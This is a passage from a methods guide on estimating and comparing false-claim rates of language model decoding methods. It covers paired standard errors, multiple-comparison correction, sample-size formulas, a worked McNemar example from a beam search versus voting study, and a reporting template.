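Doubling the number of claims checked per output barely narrows the margin of error, but spreading the same 2,000 claims over 1,000 prompts cuts it by two-fifths. Anyone who checks only some of an output's claims should pick them at random, since correct claims tend to come first. These margins don't account for labeling errors, so the real uncertainty is larger.

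With only 10 or 20 prompts, the correction is unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues found that corrected intervals were still too narrow in small samples of grouped questions, and that only a Bayesian method designed for groups performed well.

### Comparing decoding methods on the same prompts

To compare greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling, a researcher should run all three on the same prompts. An obscure bridge probably raises the false-claim rate under every method, so comparing the outputs prompt by prompt removes much of that variation. The methods make different claims, so the researcher can't match claims one to one. Instead, they subtract one output's false share from the other's. Miller gives the standard error of the average difference, where r is the correlation between the two methods' results across prompts:

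SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose the audit of 200 prompts finds false-claim rates of 40% for beam search, 45% for greedy decoding and 52% for nucleus sampling. The standard deviation across outputs is 0.30 for each method, and r is 0.6 for each pair. The 95% intervals for the differences, in percentage points, are:

| Comparison | Difference | Ignoring the pairing | Using the pairing |
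|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy minus beam | 5 | −0.9 to 10.9 | 1.3 to 8.7 |
| Nucleus minus greedy | 7 | 1.1 to 12.9 | 3.3 to 10.7 |
| Nucleus minus beam | 12 | 6.1 to 17.9 | 8.3 to 15.7 |

The difference between greedy decoding and beam search is clear only when the analysis uses the pairing. However, making three comparisons gives three chances of a false alarm. A simple correction tests each comparison at a third of the usual 5% level, which widens the first interval so that it runs from 0.5 to 9.5 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes one statistical model that handles any number of systems and groups of related questions. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for paired and grouped comparisons.

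The same figures help decide how many prompts to use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ at the usual 5% level, the researcher needs:

n = 7.84 × variance of the differences / δ²

The variance here is 0.072, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 226 prompts and a 3-point difference about 627. A test with too few prompts can miss a difference. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested whether their training method for making greedy text more stable reduced accuracy on maths problems. They found no loss on 160 questions, but a loss of 2.9 points on the full set of 1,319 (p = 0.023).

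A paired test can also mislead if one method produces few or no claims. If beam search repeats the prompt and greedy decoding doesn't, the researcher needs to report how many distinct claims each method produced, along with any outputs that contained none.

### A study in which small samples favoured the wrong method

Chermsirivatana and MacCormick (2026), in *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling*, compared beam search with sampling and voting for turning English questions into queries in SQL, a language for searching databases. They tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and limited every model to a fixed SQL grammar. In the voting method, a model generates several queries at random, a program runs them, and the most common result becomes the answer.

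Their exploratory tests on subsets of the data generally favoured sampling with voting, but tests on the full set of 1,034 examples favoured beam search. Across four model sizes, each with 1, 2, 4 or 8 beams or samples, beam search was significantly more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none.

Because each answer is right or wrong, they used McNemar's test, which looks only at examples where the two methods disagree. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 8 beams or samples:

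| Result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Only beam search correct | 154 |
| Only sampling with voting correct | 97 |
| Both correct or both wrong | 783 |

If the methods were equally good, the 251 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely (p = 0.0004). The accuracies were 50.5% and 45.0%, and their separate 95% intervals overlap slightly, so someone who checked only for overlap would have missed a clear difference.

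Chermsirivatana and MacCormick don't report the sizes or results of the subsets, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain. Chance could explain a single misleading subset. For the model in the table, sampling with voting would come out ahead in about 11% of random subsets of 100 examples. Chance is a weaker explanation if many separate subsets favored the same method. Subsets that weren't random, such as the first hundred examples in a file, could share features that suit one method.

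The study measured whether queries returned the right results, so it is weak evidence about which decoding method invents fewer facts. It also used only one random run of sampling with voting for each setting. Still, the study is a good reason to treat early results on a few prompts as practice and to base conclusions on the full planned sample.

### A reporting template

Miller recommends printing the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error beside every score. The entries below apply this to the invented audit, with outputs as the groups. The audit's greedy results might be reported like this:

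| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Base model, 350 million parameters, final checkpoint |
| Prompts | 200 opening sentences, drawn at random from all English Wikipedia articles about bridges, with the seed |
| Plan | Published before generation, with 30 separate practice prompts |
| Decoding | Greedy, 256-token limit, no repetition penalty, one run per prompt |
| Computing | Library version, graphics processor, 32-bit precision, batch size 1 |
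| Counting rule | Ten random claims per output, repeats counted once, unverifiable claims left out |
| Labels | Who or what checked the claims, and the measured error rates |
| Outputs with fewer than ten claims | None |
| False-claim rate | 900 of 2,000 claims, or 45% (95% interval 41% to 49%, based on 200 outputs) |
| Well-known bridges | 30% (22% to 38%), 50 prompts |
| Obscure bridges | 50% (45% to 55%), 150 prompts |
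| Greedy minus beam search | 5 points (1.3 to 8.7), same prompts, one of three planned comparisons |
| Files | All prompts, outputs, claims and labels |
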